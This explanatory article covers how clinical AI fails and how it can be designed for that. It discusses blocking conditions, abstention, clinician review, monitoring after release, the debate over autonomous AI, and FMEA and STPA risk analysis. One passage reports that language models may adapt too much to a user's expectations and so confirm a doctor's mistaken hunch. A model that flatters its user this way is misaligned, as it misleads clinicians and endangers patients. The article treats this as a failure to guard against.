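# Designing clinical AI for expected failure: blocking conditions, human review and correction

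## Clinical AI and the ways it fails

Clinical AI is software with a learned model whose output bears on a patient's care. In older programs, people wrote the rules by hand. A program for treating pneumonia might suggest a certain antibiotic whenever the patient is over 65 and has kidney trouble, and it will keep doing so until a programmer changes that rule. A learned model gets its behaviour from past cases instead. A training procedure runs through thousands of records and adjusts the model's internal numbers until they link the facts about each patient to what happened next. The model can pick up connections that no guideline contains, but it will also sometimes be wrong, often without any line of code being at fault. Developers and hospitals therefore have to decide beforehand which failures to expect, what should make the software stop, who reviews its output and how to correct errors.

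### Risk scores, image readers and language-model assistants

A risk score uses facts from a patient's record, such as age, diagnoses and laboratory results, to produce a number or a category, such as the patient's chance of returning to hospital within a month. In 2024, 71% of American hospitals had this sort of predictive AI built into their electronic record system, up from 66% in 2023, according to ASTP (2025), the US federal office for health information technology. Most of these hospitals had checked their models for accuracy and bias, but fewer had checked all or most of them.

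An image reader marks what looks abnormal in a scan, photograph or video. AI Highlights, which the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) cleared on 25 September 2026, reads images of the small bowel taken by a camera in a capsule that the patient swallows. It shows the physician the frames with suspected lesions first. Its maker, CapsoVision (2026), says the tool is meant to save reading time and does not replace the physician's diagnosis.

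Most of the clinical AI that the FDA has authorised reads medical images. The FDA's *AI-Enabled Medical Devices List* held 1,614 entries after its update of 4 September 2026, according to IntuitionLabs, a software vendor. GigHz's *Three in Four FDA Authorizations of AI Medical Devices Were in Radiology* (2026), citing a study by the company's founder, reports that the agency's radiology panel had reviewed 76.5% of the 1,430 entries up to the end of 2025. Authorisation counts are a poor guide to how many hospitals use the devices. The list is also incomplete, because the FDA finds entries by looking for AI terms in public summaries.

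A language-model assistant takes in text and produces text using a large language model, which its developers trained on enormous amounts of writing to predict the next words. *Applications of Large Language Models in Radiation Oncology* (Ding, Holmes and colleagues, 2026) describes assistants that draft replies to patients' messages, summarise a chart before a visit, or turn free-text notes into structured data. The most common product is probably the note-taker that listens to a consultation and writes it up. Of the 27 US health-care leaders in TechTarget's *AI testing, validation common but inconsistent across healthcare providers*, 52% said their organisations had one.

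Estimates of how widely these assistants are used vary between surveys. In 2024, 31.5% of non-federal US hospitals had generative AI (AI that composes text or images) in their record system, according to a survey in Becker's Hospital Review's *Half of US hospitals to adopt generative AI by end of 2025*. By 2026, 54.8% of the 235 organisations in NewsBreak's *Key takeaways from the Digital Health Most Wired National Trends Report* had fully adopted it, up from 31% a year earlier, though organisations that enter a survey of digital maturity are probably keener than average. More than half of physicians now use AI every day, according to a November survey by Doximity, an online network for doctors, described in Vaidya (2026), *Despite concerns, AI becomes daily fixture in physician workflows*. The American Medical Association's figure of 81% is also quoted, but IntuitionLabs points out that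 it counts any awareness or use of AI.

Almost none of this use has gone through device review. As of September 2026, the FDA had authorised no device that runs on a language model or other generative AI, according to The Medical Futurist's *The Current State Of Over 1600 FDA-Approved, AI-Based Medical Devices* (2026). Some of the use is also unofficial. A *Nature* review by Clusmann and colleagues warns of "shadow use", in which clinicians turn to general-purpose models without their hospital's safeguards (summarised in EKFZ for Digital Health's *Large Language Models in Medicine*, 2026).

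### The main families of failure

A failure mode is a specific way a system can go wrong, such as missing a recent laboratory result. Design teams list and rank failure modes before release, and these tend to fall into a few categories.

The most obvious way clinical AI fails is by producing a wrong output. One American risk score was meant to find patients who needed extra care, but its developers used past health-care costs as a proxy for how ill people were. Black patients had less access to care than white patients with the same needs, so less had been spent on them, and the score rated them as healthier than equally sick white patients. According to a commentary in Fortune (2023), it undercounted the Black patients who needed more care by over half; after a correction, the share it identified rose from 18% to 47%. The score predicted cost well, but cost was the wrong thing to predict.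 Language models also produce wrong output when they hallucinate, which means they make plausible statements that have no basis. *Artificial intelligence in medicine* (2026), an article in the *Cleveland Clinic Journal of Medicine*, gives the hypothetical case of a clinician who asks for the side effects of a new antibiotic and gets a list that includes some no trial has recorded.

An omission is harder to notice because every diagnosis the model does list may be reasonable. The same article considers pneumonia from *Chlamydia psittaci*, a bacterium that people catch from birds and that can cause headache and rash. If the training text contained few such cases, the model will probably leave the disease off its list of possible diagnoses unless the user mentions a sick parrot.

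Some failures start with stale or conflicting input. A model whose training text ends in late 2024 may have learned nothing about avian influenza in the United States, in which case it would not suggest that diagnosis for a Californian dairy farmer with a flu-like illness. The patient's record can also be out of date or wrong. Ding and colleagues describe an assistant that searched the charts of 895 cancer patients for recurrences and for a complication of radiotherapy, and compared its findings with the hospital's own registry. Experts traced most of the mismatches to mistakes in the registry, which is worrying for any system that takes a registry as its input.

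Every system is also intended for certain patients, and using it on others is a failure even when the software runs perfectly. AI Highlights is for people over two years old whose physicians suspect bleeding in the small bowel. A physician who runs it on a study for suspected Crohn's disease has no evidence that its marks mean anything. Other mismatches may be less obvious. Suppose a model for pulmonary embolism (a clot in the lung) was trained on patients at large referral hospitals, where calf pain often accompanied a clot. It may also flag a clot in a young athlete whose calf pain comes from a pulled muscle.

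Drift is a change in patients, equipment or practice after release that can make a model less accurate. For example, a model might learn which antibiotic cures pneumonia in a given city. If bacterial resistance to that drug then spreads, a growing share of the model's suggestions will fail, even though the software has not changed and is still used for the intended patients.

The last family of failures is misuse of the output by its reader. The Cleveland Clinic article cites the case of a patient who asked ChatGPT for medical advice, took bromide supplements based on the answer and developed bromism (bromide poisoning). Clinicians are susceptible to a similar problem called automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output despite contrary evidence or to miss what it failed to flag. Clusmann and colleagues add that language models may adapt too much to what the user seems to expect,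 so a doctor with a mistaken hunch can get an answer that supports it.

Harm in the bromism case required both a bad answer and a person who acted on it, and harm usually requires more than one thing to go wrong. Safety engineers therefore distinguish a failure mode from a hazard, which is a state of the whole care process that can lead to patient harm. For example, overlooking a laboratory result is a failure mode, and the resulting hazard is that a patient with failing kidneys has a valid prescription for a drug the kidneys should clear, and nobody is due to review the prescription for six months.

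### Why many failures are silent

A silent failure is an error that gives no sign of itself when it happens. Most software fails visibly, by crashing or returning an error code. A learned model returns the same kind of output whether it is right or wrong, so a displayed risk of 12% looks the same in either case.

Language models produce probable wording, so their answers read well even where the training data were thin. For a patient with a cough, no fever and a prescription for high-dose steroids, an assistant might report that the lack of fever makes pneumonia less likely. This sounds sensible but is wrong here, because steroids suppress fever. The risks in an FDA discussion paper of August 2026 include hallucinations that "appear entirely credible", as summarised in Mondaq's *A US Discussion Paper On How To Regulate Generative AI-enabled Medical Devices* (2026). The Cleveland Clinic article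 suggests that clinicians ask the same question in two different ways and compare the answers. This will catch some errors, but not those that appear in both answers.

Omissions are hard to notice because nothing appears on the screen to question. Evidence of an error also often appears late or somewhere else. For example, a patient with a falsely low risk score goes home without further tests. If she then falls ill and goes to another hospital, the first hospital may never connect the two events.

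Statistics could in principle reveal drift that no single case shows, but only if someone collects them. Only 16.4% of AI users in the Most Wired survey had a plan for monitoring a model after deployment. There is also little evidence from before deployment. Lunde (2026), in *1,357 AI medical devices cleared, 3 actually tested on patient outcomes*, searched trial registers and publications for every AI device that the FDA had cleared by early December 2025. The search found 34 devices with a registered prospective trial and three with an evaluation of outcomes such as deaths or readmissions. In December 2026 the FDA gave ECRI (2026), a nonprofit that tests medical devices, a contract to track how AI devices perform in American hospitals. According to ECRI, hospitals lack a consistent way to tell whether the tools they have deployed work as intended.

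### Why no error rate of zero is to be had

Better data and engineering remove many errors but cannot remove all of them, because different diseases can share the same findings. Suppose 100 patients arrive with identical symptoms, ages and test results, and 70 of them have disease A and 30 have disease B. A program given only those findings cannot tell the two groups apart. The best it can do is answer "A" every time, which will be wrong for 30 patients. More training data would give a more precise estimate of the 70:30 split but would not prevent those 30 errors.

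Franco, Febres and colleagues (2025), in *The Art of Misclassification*, put this in general form. Let $f_\alpha(x)$ be how common a set of findings $x$ is among patients with disease $\alpha$. If the diseases are equally common, the share of patients with findings $x$ who have disease $\alpha$ is

$$p(x,\alpha) = \frac{f_\alpha(x)}{\sum_\beta f_\beta(x)}$$

The best classifier names the most likely disease at each $x$, so its error there is $1 - \max_\alpha p(x,\alpha)$. Averaging this over all patients gives the lowest possible error rate, which no architecture or amount of data can reduce. Franco and colleagues define the limit through entropy, a measure of how mixed the classes are, which they scale to match this error. Their simplest example has two classes and one measurement between 0 and 1. As the measurement rises, one class becomes steadily more common and the other steadily rarer.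 Even the best possible classifier gets one case in four wrong here. When they trained real models on this problem, a large neural network did worse than a small one.

Carlos Gershenson, one of the paper's authors, gives a real example in *AI’s Errors May Be Impossible to Eliminate*, an essay on the website Naked Capitalism. His group used the records of more than half a million students to predict which ones would finish their degrees on time, and the best algorithms reached about 80% accuracy. Many students were identical on every recorded feature, but some of them finished on time and others did not. He expects the same overlap in medicine, where a fever can come from a respiratory illness or a digestive one.

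The error floor depends on the task. Metzner, Schilling and colleagues (2022), in *Classification at the Accuracy Limit*, also derive a limit from overlapping categories, but they find that some human categories, including sleep stages, separate fairly well. The floor also depends on which findings are available, so adding a test that distinguishes A from B lowers it. Many of the failures described above are unrelated to the floor. If the software misses last week's kidney result when it is in the record, the floor doesn't excuse the error, because the case was not ambiguous.

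A developer can always trade one error for another. If all 100 patients get the further test, nobody with disease B goes unnoticed, but 70 people with disease A will have had a test they may not have needed.

### The prescription example

The same trade-off arises in more routine work, such as renewing prescriptions. In an example with invented numbers, an assistant built on a language model handles 1,000 repeat-prescription requests a week, 20 of which are unsafe to renew. A request might be unsafe because the patient's kidney function has fallen since the last prescription. The kidneys clear many drugs from the blood, so a drug can now build up at a dose that was right last year. The assistant reads the patient's record and either drafts a renewal or passes the request on.

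A *blocking condition* is a requirement, set in advance, that must be met before the system or its user can continue. In this example, the assistant might draft nothing until the record holds a recent kidney test. A *hard stop* is a block that the user cannot pass alone, and a *soft stop* is a warning that the user can dismiss. Either can result in a *false stop*, which blocks a safe case, or a *missed stop*, which fails to block an unsafe one (here, one of the 20).

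*Abstention* means the model declines to answer because it lacks sufficient information or competence. *Escalation* means the system hands the case to a human as urgently as the case requires. A system can abstain without escalating. For example, if an assistant declines to draft a prescription renewal and leaves the request at the bottom of a queue, the patient may run out of tablets.

A *review point* is a fixed point in the workflow where a named human must judge an output before it takes effect, such as when a doctor signs each drafted renewal. A *correction path* is the planned set of steps for repairing a detected error in the patient's care, the record and the model. If the doctor signs an unsafe renewal and a pharmacist notices it a week later, staff have to call the patient, change the dose, put the new kidney result where the assistant will find it next time, and tell the developer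 about the case.

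## Four views on where safety should come from

A hospital that installs the renewal assistant has to decide what will stop the 20 unsafe requests each week. It could rely mainly on the developer's design, on the doctor who signs, or on staff who track results after release and fix what goes wrong. It could also let the assistant renew some prescriptions without a doctor. Each option has serious advocates, most of whom have a professional or financial stake in the answer.

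### Safety designed in by the developer

The case for this view starts from how little a clinician can do about a badly built tool. *Clinician in the loop* (Toro-Tobon et al., *BMJ*, 2026) describes an endocrinologist who examines a patient's thyroid by ultrasound and sees a harmless cyst, which an AI tool flags as highly suspicious for cancer. If she goes along with the tool, the patient may have a needless biopsy. If she overrides it, she has to document her reasons and reassure the patient, and she may be liable for the delay if the lump turns out to be cancer. She cannot see how the tool reached its answer or repair it. The developer could have tested it on more cysts or made it show what looked suspicious, but neither can be done during the consultation.

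Toro-Tobon and colleagues report that the FDA, the European Union and the World Health Organization all recommend that clinicians approve AI outputs before anyone acts on them, but they argue that this asks too much of people already at the limits of their time and attention, and makes them "the final guarantors of the systems' safety". Abulibdeh and colleagues (2026) likewise describe human oversight as mostly "symbolic reassurance" in their *Lancet* viewpoint, *Who's really in the loop?* The consultancy Hardian Health, in *Clinician in the AI Loop*, calls the reviewing clinician a "crutch" that lets manufacturers move risk out of their products and onto users.

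A developer who took this responsibility back would need more than a good accuracy figure. Habli, Sujan and Lawton, in *Moving beyond the AI sales pitch* (2024), ask for evidence of clinical safety beyond general performance metrics. In the renewal example, an assistant that approved every request would be right 980 times in 1,000, or 98% accurate, but would let through all 20 unsafe renewals. Evidence of safety has to address the hazard itself, for instance by showing that the assistant never drafts a renewal without the required kidney test. Habli and colleagues also want clinicians to look at the entire system of care and judge whether a tool suits their own setting.

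This view is better supported on what clinicians can't do than on what developers can. Regulators treat diagnostic AI in radiology as a medical device, so its maker is accountable to them. But Toro-Tobon and colleagues note that hospitals often build their own risk scores for emergency departments without any regulation, and that the generative AI in primary care is often a general-purpose product. Its developer may never have designed it for renewing prescriptions, in which case no one has done the safety work this view depends on.

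Moving responsibility to developers would benefit doctors, who would face less legal risk when a tool misleads them. A consultancy may also gain work if manufacturers have to produce more evidence. These interests don't refute the thyroid example, because the patient would have the same problem even if nobody could sue.

### The final decision left to a clinician

The American Medical Association (AMA), which represents US physicians, also worries about faulty tools but draws a different conclusion. *The Physician's Role in the Digital and AI Era of Medicine* (2026) accepts that AI will take over some tasks, but holds that physicians must still weigh competing risks and fit each decision to the patient's circumstances, preferences and goals. Policies that AMA members adopted in June 2026 describe AI as an "assistive tool", not an autonomous decision-maker. In Axios' *Doctors argue their role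 in the age of AI* (2026), John Whyte, the AMA's chief executive, doubts that anyone with chest pain wants to go to an emergency room and have a language model treat them.

There are two arguments here, and the stronger one is about knowledge. *Clinicians in the Loop of Medical AI* (2026), a law article, divides the job of governing medical AI into levels. The FDA or a national accreditor can check whether a product works in general, and a hospital can check whether it works on its own patients. The clinician is presumably the one who knows whether it works for the patient in the room. In the renewal example, a patient might mention that her tablets make her dizzy and that she takes only half of them, while the record still shows the full dose. An assistant that reads the record perfectly will draft a renewal for a dose she isn't taking, but her doctor can ask her about it.

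The other argument is about accountability. A patient can ask a doctor to explain a decision, and can complain to a licensing board if the explanation is bad. The AMA holds that patients will continue to need this from a person. How far this argument applies depends on what the doctor is accountable for. In November 2026 the AMA resolved to seek laws that protect physicians who decline to use an AI tool or follow its advice, according to NewsBreak's *AMA Seeks Legal Protection for Doctors Who Reject AI Advice*. The same policy would make vendors, manufacturers or distributors liable when a defective product harms a patient. It's consistent to hold a doctor responsible for the decision and a company for the product, but the two responsibilities overlap when a doctor accepts bad advice from a defective tool. The AMA would then hold the company liable, and on this point it agrees with those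 who want safety designed into the tool.

A doctor's signature also means little if the doctor has no real chance to disagree. In *Meaningful oversight of medical AI beyond human in the loop*, Van de Sande, Economou-Zavlanos and van Genderen set four conditions for useful review. The reviewer must know the system, have time to assess its output, have the authority to challenge it, and be able to intervene in practice. Even two minutes on each of the 1,000 weekly renewal requests would take a doctor about 33 hours, most of a full-time job. Experiments can test whether reviewers who have enough time catch the errors.

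The AMA's position is also more flexible than its slogans suggest. In October 2026 it released a framework for agentic AI, meaning AI that carries out tasks as well as advising on them. Kallur's summary, *American Medical Association Releases AI Governance Framework*, gives the central principle as "clinical authority should be earned through evidence", with oversight able to change as the evidence does. That leaves room for a system to earn more independence. Other physicians want to rule that out. A resolution submitted to the AMA in March 2026 called on it to draft model laws against using AI as a substitute for physicians in prescribing, and against letting state medical boards license AI "providers".

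Physicians have an interest in remaining necessary. In the AMA's survey (AMA, 2026), 88% of physicians were concerned about losing skills to AI, and they ranked clear liability rules first among the regulatory steps that would build their trust. The AMA's financial interests are more mixed. It maintains the billing codes used in American health care, and it has proposed new ones for analyses that an algorithm performs without a physician. According to National Law Review's *American Medical Association's New AI Billing Codes Draw Nursing Opposition*, nursing organisations object that hospitals could then bill for an algorithm's output while bedside nurses still have no billing of their own.

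### Release, measurement and correction

Both views so far rely on stopping an error before it reaches a patient. Coleman and Pencina (2025), in *Targeted Postmarket Surveillance*, a paper from the Paragon Health Institute, doubt that anyone can do enough in advance. They are concerned with devices that can give different outputs for the same input, such as a mammogram, either straight away or months later. Some of these devices keep learning from new data after release. A regulator who tests one before release sees only how it behaves at that time. A problem may not appear until the data have shifted, so more testing before release would not necessarily help. They would therefore retest or monitor devices in use, concentrating on those with both variable output and a real risk of harm.

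They also argue that rules can hurt patients. A slow review keeps a useful device off the market, and an untargeted review adds costs for devices whose variation is harmless. Large hospitals can afford these costs more easily than small ones.

The harm from delaying a useful tool is easy to miss because nobody files incident reports about it. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that busy doctors sign 10 of the 20 unsafe renewals each week without the assistant and would sign 6 with it. Over a year's delay, they would sign 208 more unsafe renewals than they would have with the assistant. If instead the assistant makes doctors careless and they sign 14 a week, releasing it early leads to 40 extra unsafe renewals if the hospital notices after ten weeks, and 208 if nobody notices for a year. The case for early release therefore depends heavily on how quickly someone detects the harm and acts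 on it.

Glenn Cohen, a Harvard law professor, gives some support to both sides of this calculation in Harvard Gazette's *AI is speeding into healthcare. Who should regulate it?* (2026). He thinks the full FDA process would often be too slow and expensive. He also thinks an AI tool's performance depends on how each hospital uses it, which is a good reason to measure it there. He says federal regulators never review the vast majority of medical AI, so for most tools, heavy rules before release would be new. He also warns that a bad tool can spread quickly enough to put more people at risk than the average device does.

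The US government has moved towards this view. In November 2026 the Centers for Medicare and Medicaid Services (CMS), which runs the main public health insurance programmes, published a non-binding roadmap with a "better than today" standard for clinical AI. National Law Review's *CMS Releases Expansive Clinical Super Intelligence Roadmap* (2026) interprets this standard and the emphasis on monitoring after release as a sign that CMS may support early adoption even where some risks remain. The standard is sensible in principle, because care without the tool is also imperfect, but it requires a fair measurement of today's care. CMS cites a study in which a Microsoft tool correctly diagnosed 85.5% of challenging cases and practising physicians about 20%. Physicians are right far more often on ordinary cases, so the study is little evidence of how the tool would compare with them on routine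 work such as renewals.

Nobody in this camp wants to abolish checks before release. Coleman and Pencina call them "still necessary", though insufficient. They also believe that some manufacturers have a good legal reason to join a voluntary monitoring scheme. Under the learned intermediary rule, an American legal doctrine, a manufacturer that disclosed a device's risks may escape some liability because a clinician chose to use it. Coleman and Pencina believe the rule would not protect makers of complex AI that clinicians cannot properly assess, which gives those makers a reason to join. That incentive would be weaker if courts decided that the rule does protect them.

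Coleman advises health-care companies, including on evaluating start-up products, and Pencina is chief data scientist at Duke Health, which gives him expertise in monitoring AI and perhaps also a professional stake in it. Hospitals also have reasons to like this approach. In February 2026 the American Hospital Association asked the government to avoid standalone AI rules and to set risk-based monitoring standards for devices in use, according to *AHA urges HHS to align AI rules with existing healthcare regulations* in Becker's Hospital Review. The association also said that Medicare does not fully cover what hospitals spend on AI. It asked for clinicians to be involved when insurers use AI to deny care, which suggests that hospitals don't see monitoring as a replacement for human judgement in every setting.

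### Fewer human checks on proven systems

Hospital executives who have to staff the reviews tend to be less committed to them. Sri Adusumalli, the chief health information officer of Penn Medicine, told a conference in April 2026 that people are "terrible at vigilance" over algorithms and that there are too few people to do it. He concluded that hospitals cannot keep relying on human review as their main safeguard. Michael Pfeffer of Stanford Health Care, on the same panel, said that a human check on every output is neither feasible nor always necessary, since physicians who trust a tool will not verify each summary and citation. He would keep people involved where a person has to act, for example to give fluids to a patient whom the AI has identified as deteriorating. Neither proposes a general rule for withdrawing checks in *As AI identifies more at-risk patients, health systems face a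 capacity challenge*, Becker's Hospital Review's report of the discussion, but their remarks explain why someone might want one.

*Will Autonomous AI Exceed AI-Aided Physicians as the Best Medical Care?*, published in *JAMA* in August 2026, makes a much stronger claim. Ezekiel Emanuel, Abe Baker-Butler, Neal Khosla and Vinod Khosla argue that generative AI already rivals or outperforms physicians at taking a history, listing possible diagnoses, choosing tests, prescribing according to guidelines and managing chronic disease. They expect the gap to widen as AI improves and physicians lose practice. Once AI alone is consistently better than a human alone, they say, adding a human to correct it is "likely to worsen rather than improve AI performance".

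This sounds paradoxical, because a second pair of eyes ought to help. The explanation is that a reviewer can also overturn correct decisions. Let $e$ be the share of decisions that the AI gets wrong, $c$ the share of those errors that the reviewer corrects, and $w$ the share of correct decisions that the reviewer wrongly overturns. The error rate after review is

$$e(1-c) + w(1-e)$$

and review reduces the number of errors only if $ce > w(1-e)$.

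Suppose a doctor corrects half of the renewal assistant's errors and wrongly overturns 1% of its correct decisions. If the assistant makes 100 errors in 1,000 requests, the doctor removes 50 and adds 9, which leaves 59. If a better assistant makes only 10 errors, the same doctor removes 5 and adds about 10, which leaves about 15. Review adds more errors than it removes when the assistant makes fewer than about 20 errors in 1,000 requests. The share of errors the doctor corrects, $c$, may also fall as the assistant improves, because people tend to pay less attention when a system is nearly always right. AHRQ, the US agency for research on health-care quality, calls this risk vigilance decrement.

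Some errors are worse than others, but the calculation treats them all as equally bad. Most of the doctor's mistaken reversals would delay a safe renewal and leave the patient needing a phone call or a blood test, while an unsafe renewal that goes ahead can poison someone. A hospital could reasonably keep a review that raises the total number of errors if it removes enough of the dangerous ones. The hospital could also let the doctor stop renewals but not approve requests that the assistant has refused.

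It's also unclear how well the evidence of AI's superiority applies to practice. *Why are humans still in the loop with advancing AI capabilities?* (2026), an article in *BMJ Digital Health & AI*, reports that AI systems alone can outperform humans who use those same systems on complex medical reasoning, but acknowledges that such studies don't reflect the breadth or depth of clinical work. A written case gives the model the relevant facts, whereas in practice some facts, such as a patient taking only half her tablets, may be known only if the patient mentions them. Whyte made a similar point in his reply to the *JAMA* article, saying he does not think that simply performing a diagnostic test amounts to practising medicine.

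Advocates of autonomous AI differ over how a system should qualify for use. *A Licensure Framework for Autonomous Clinical AI* (2026) argues that the shortage of clinicians creates demand for AI that makes decisions without a clinician reviewing each case. It proposes a licensing system like the one for doctors. Axios' *Future of Health Care* names its authors as Alon Bergman, Robert Wachter and Emanuel. Emanuel's other article cites Wachter as an opponent, for predicting that physicians with AI will deliver the best care and AI alone the economy version. Someone can consider AI alone second best and still want to license it, if the realistic alternative for many patients is a long wait. In October 2026 Abu Dhabi's health department published a more cautious scheme, in which a system needs stronger evidence for each wider set of clinical activities. The scheme keeps physician oversight at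 every level, according to Global Times' *The Department of Health* (2026).

The financial interests are most obvious here. Vinod Khosla founded the investment firm Khosla Ventures and Neal Khosla runs Curai Health, according to TechTarget's *AMA, DiMe launch AI framework for physicians amid rapid tech progress*. Hospital executives also stand to save on staff if fewer outputs need review, although the panel's immediate worry was having too few people to treat the patients AI identifies.

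### What the four views share

Proponents of all four views expect clinical AI to make errors. Those who want better design think clinicians will fail to catch them. The AMA wants physicians to step in when a tool fails a patient. Coleman and Pencina would look for the errors that appear after release. Emanuel and his co-authors claim only that AI will make fewer errors than a physician working alone or with AI.

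The positions also overlap in practice. A hospital could require a recent kidney test for some drugs, have a doctor sign the risky renewals, let the assistant handle the rest and track what happens to the patients. The argument would then be about how many renewals go in each group, and who pays when the hospital gets it wrong. Part of that argument is about values. Someone who believes that patients are owed a human decision-maker may want one even where the error rate is higher. Most of the remaining disagreement turns on six questions of fact:

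- Can developers foresee the important failures before release, or do too many appear only in use?
- Do blocking conditions prevent more harm than they cause through delays and ignored warnings?
- Can a model tell when it lacks the information or competence to continue?
- Do clinicians catch the errors that hospitals ask them to review?
- Once someone has found an error, does the correction reach the patient, the record and the model?
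- Do errors last longer when developers, hospitals or clinicians deny that they happen?

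## Can failures be foreseen at design time?

Coleman and Pencina want regulators to monitor devices in use because they doubt that anyone can find enough of the failures beforehand. Whether they are right depends partly on how developers look for failures. In failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA), developers go through a process step by step and consider how each step could go wrong. In system-theoretic process analysis (STPA), they start from the harm and consider which actions by people or software could lead to it, even when every part works as designed. Both methods can include only failures that somebody thinks of or sees in a test.

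### How FMEA works

Aerospace and car companies used failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA) before hospitals took it up in the early 1990s. *Failure mode and effects analysis outputs* (Shebl, Franklin and Barber, 2012) describes how hospitals use it. A hospital picks a risky process and brings together people from several professions to draw it as a flowchart. The team lists what could fail at each point, with causes and effects, then scores each failure and recommends safeguards.

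For the renewal assistant, the team might consist of a doctor, a pharmacist, a receptionist and a developer. Their flowchart has five steps: the patient asks for more tablets, the assistant reads the record, it drafts a renewal or passes the request on, the doctor signs, and the pharmacy dispenses the drug. While reading the record, the assistant could miss a fall in kidney function because the latest result is in a scanned letter it can't read. While drafting, it could write the wrong brand name for the right drug.

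Each failure gets three scores, usually from 1 to 10. Severity is how much harm the failure could do, and occurrence is how often it happens. Detectability is how likely the failure is to slip through, so a high detectability score confusingly means that the failure is hard to detect. On a scale that medical physicists use for radiotherapy, occurrence runs from under 0.01% of cases to over 5%, and detectability from less than a 1 in 10,000 chance of going unnoticed to more than 1 in 5. The team multiplies the three scores to get a risk priority number:

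$$\text{RPN} = S \times O \times D$$

It ranks the failures by this number, assigns safeguards to the highest-ranked ones, and scores those failures again to see whether the safeguards have helped enough.

In *Towards Quality Management of Machine Learning Systems for Medical Applications*, Mercolli, Rominger and Shi (2022) work through the example of a learned model that marks tumours on a scan for a physician to interpret. They treat the model as one more step in the workflow, so a team can score its possible failures without knowing how it works. Each score multiplies the failure's frequency, severity and difficulty of detection. A hardware fault is rare and obvious, so it scores only 1 × 5 × 1 = 5. For wrong output after small changes in the input, they assume the worst about detection and get 3 × 8 × 10 = 240, the highest score in their example.

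They then draw a fault tree, which starts from the final harm and works backwards through its possible causes. An "or" gate means that any one cause is enough, and an "and" gate means that all the causes must occur together. A wrong prescription falls under an "and" gate because it requires both a faulty output and a physician who doesn't notice it. The physician's review therefore justifies a lower detectability score on the second pass. However, Mercolli and colleagues advise against relying on a single barrier, and the lower score is only as reliable as the evidence that physicians do notice faulty outputs.

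In the renewal example, the missed fall in kidney function might score 9 for severity, 3 for occurrence and 8 for detectability, which multiply to 216. The team could add a blocking condition that stops the assistant from drafting anything until ordinary software has found a recent kidney test in the record. If this lowers occurrence to 1, the product falls to 72. Severity stays at 9 because a wrong dose would do as much harm as before. The team would have to decide separately how recent the test must be, since a strict rule also delays safe renewals.

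Different people may give the same failure different scores. Bednarczyk, Zaghir and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Evaluating Patient Safety Risks in Generative AI*, using failure mode, effects and criticality analysis (FMECA), a variant of FMEA that explicitly rates how critical each failure is, though hospital FMEAs usually do this too. A panel of eight experts in Geneva drew up 14 failure modes for discharge summaries written by a language model, with five-point scales for occurrence, severity and detectability. Reviewers then independently marked up 36 summaries written from real hospital data. Their agreement improved from the first round to the second, when it was moderate to substantial on which failures were present and good on how severe and how detectable they were.

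This is encouraging because it means reviewers can learn to use such a list consistently. But the 36 summaries came from only four patients, so the reviewers saw few kinds of illness. They could also agree on all 14 failure modes and still miss one that isn't on the list. The study's more useful idea may be to apply the list to real output. Before release, a developer can run a language model on thousands of old cases and count how often it fails, whereas a team planning a new ward procedure would have to guess.

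### Why the milder failure can rank first

Suppose the renewal team also scores the error of naming the wrong brand. The patient gets the right drug in an unfamiliar box, which may cause confusion or extra cost but rarely injury. The team gives this error 4 for severity, but it happens more often than the missed kidney result and is just as hard to spot.

| Failure | Severity | Occurrence | Detectability | RPN |
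|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong brand name | 4 | 7 | 8 | 224 |
| Missed fall in kidney function | 9 | 3 | 8 | 216 |

The wrong brand name ranks first, although few doctors would fix it before a failure that can poison someone. If the hospital acts only on numbers above 220, it will correct the brand names but not the kidney results.

The scores are ordinal, so they give an order but not the size of the gaps. A severity of 8 is worse than a severity of 4 but not necessarily twice as bad, yet multiplying the scores treats it that way. The distortion can be large. The top occurrence score stands for failures at least 500 times as common as those at the bottom, but it makes the product only ten times as large.

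The ranking can also change even if the failures stay the same. An ordinal scale records only order, so the team could have rated the kidney failure's severity 10 instead of 9 without changing the information, as long as everything else stayed in the same order. The kidney failure would then have scored 240 and ranked first. Small revisions also affect the scores unevenly. Raising both occurrence scores by one point takes the kidney failure to 288 and the brand name to 256, which reverses the order.

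Shebl and colleagues also point out that the 1,000 possible combinations of scores produce only 120 different numbers, so very different risks often tie. The products 60, 72 and 120 can each come from 24 combinations. The gaps between numbers are also uneven. The highest possible number is 1,000 and the next is 900.

Similar reversals happen in real analyses. In *Use of Large Language Models to Enhance Failure Mode and Effects Analysis* (Nair, Court and colleagues, 2026), experts scored the failures of radiotherapy planning software. They gave biased output for certain ethnic groups a severity of 5 and an RPN of 105, but wrongly configured user permissions a severity of 9 and an RPN of only 90. This ordering may be defensible, since the permissions problem was easier to detect, but readers can't tell from the RPN alone whether the experts would defend it.

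Hospitals also disagree about which risk scores count as high. *Use of Failure Mode and Effect Analysis Methods*, a review of hospital care for children and adolescents, includes analyses that set the limit at 65, 150 and 212.5. The hospital with the limit of 65 rated severity out of 5 instead of 10, so its scores can't be compared directly with the others.

A simple fix is to require a safeguard for every failure above a certain severity, whatever the product of its scores. The 2019 handbook from the American and German car industry bodies, AIAG and VDA, goes further. It replaces the product with a table that gives each combination of scores a high, medium or low priority, with most weight on severity. *Prioritization of Medical Errors in Patient Safety Management* proposes fuzzy sets, a mathematical way to record how unsure the experts are about each score. This represents doubt more honestly,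 but someone still has to decide how much weight to give frequency relative to severity.

If a team can test the software, estimating real quantities is probably better than using scores. Suppose the team estimates from tests on old requests that the assistant misses a decline in kidney function once in 2,000 requests and writes a wrong brand name once in 100. At 1,000 requests a week, it would miss about 26 declines and write 520 wrong brand names a year. If doctors overlook the same share of each, the team has to decide whether 20 wrong brand names are worse than one missed decline in kidney function. This is still a value judgement, but a doctor or a patient can understand and dispute it.

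### How STPA works

Patients can come to harm even when no part of a system has failed. Thomas (2024), in *STPA Introduction*, gives the example of a spacecraft that is landing. Its legs vibrate as they unfold, and the computer receives a signal that the spacecraft has touched down. The computer turns off the thrusters, as it should after touchdown, and the spacecraft crashes. Leveson, in *STPA Handbook*, attributes accidents like this to unsafe interactions between components, which can occur even when no component has failed.

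In the first of STPA's four steps, the team names the losses it wants to prevent, the hazards that could lead to them, and a constraint that would rule out each hazard. For renewals, one loss is a patient being poisoned, the hazard is a valid prescription for a dose the kidneys can't clear, and the constraint is that no such prescription may become valid.

Next, the team draws a diagram of who controls what and what information each controller gets back. The assistant produces drafts, the doctor signs or rejects them, and the laboratory sends results to the record that the assistant and the doctor both use.

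The team then asks when each action in the drawing would be unsafe. The action might be missing when someone needs it, or happen when it shouldn't. It might come too early, too late or in the wrong order, or stop too soon or go on too long. Finally, the team works out what could cause each unsafe action, such as missing feedback or a mistaken belief about what someone else has checked.

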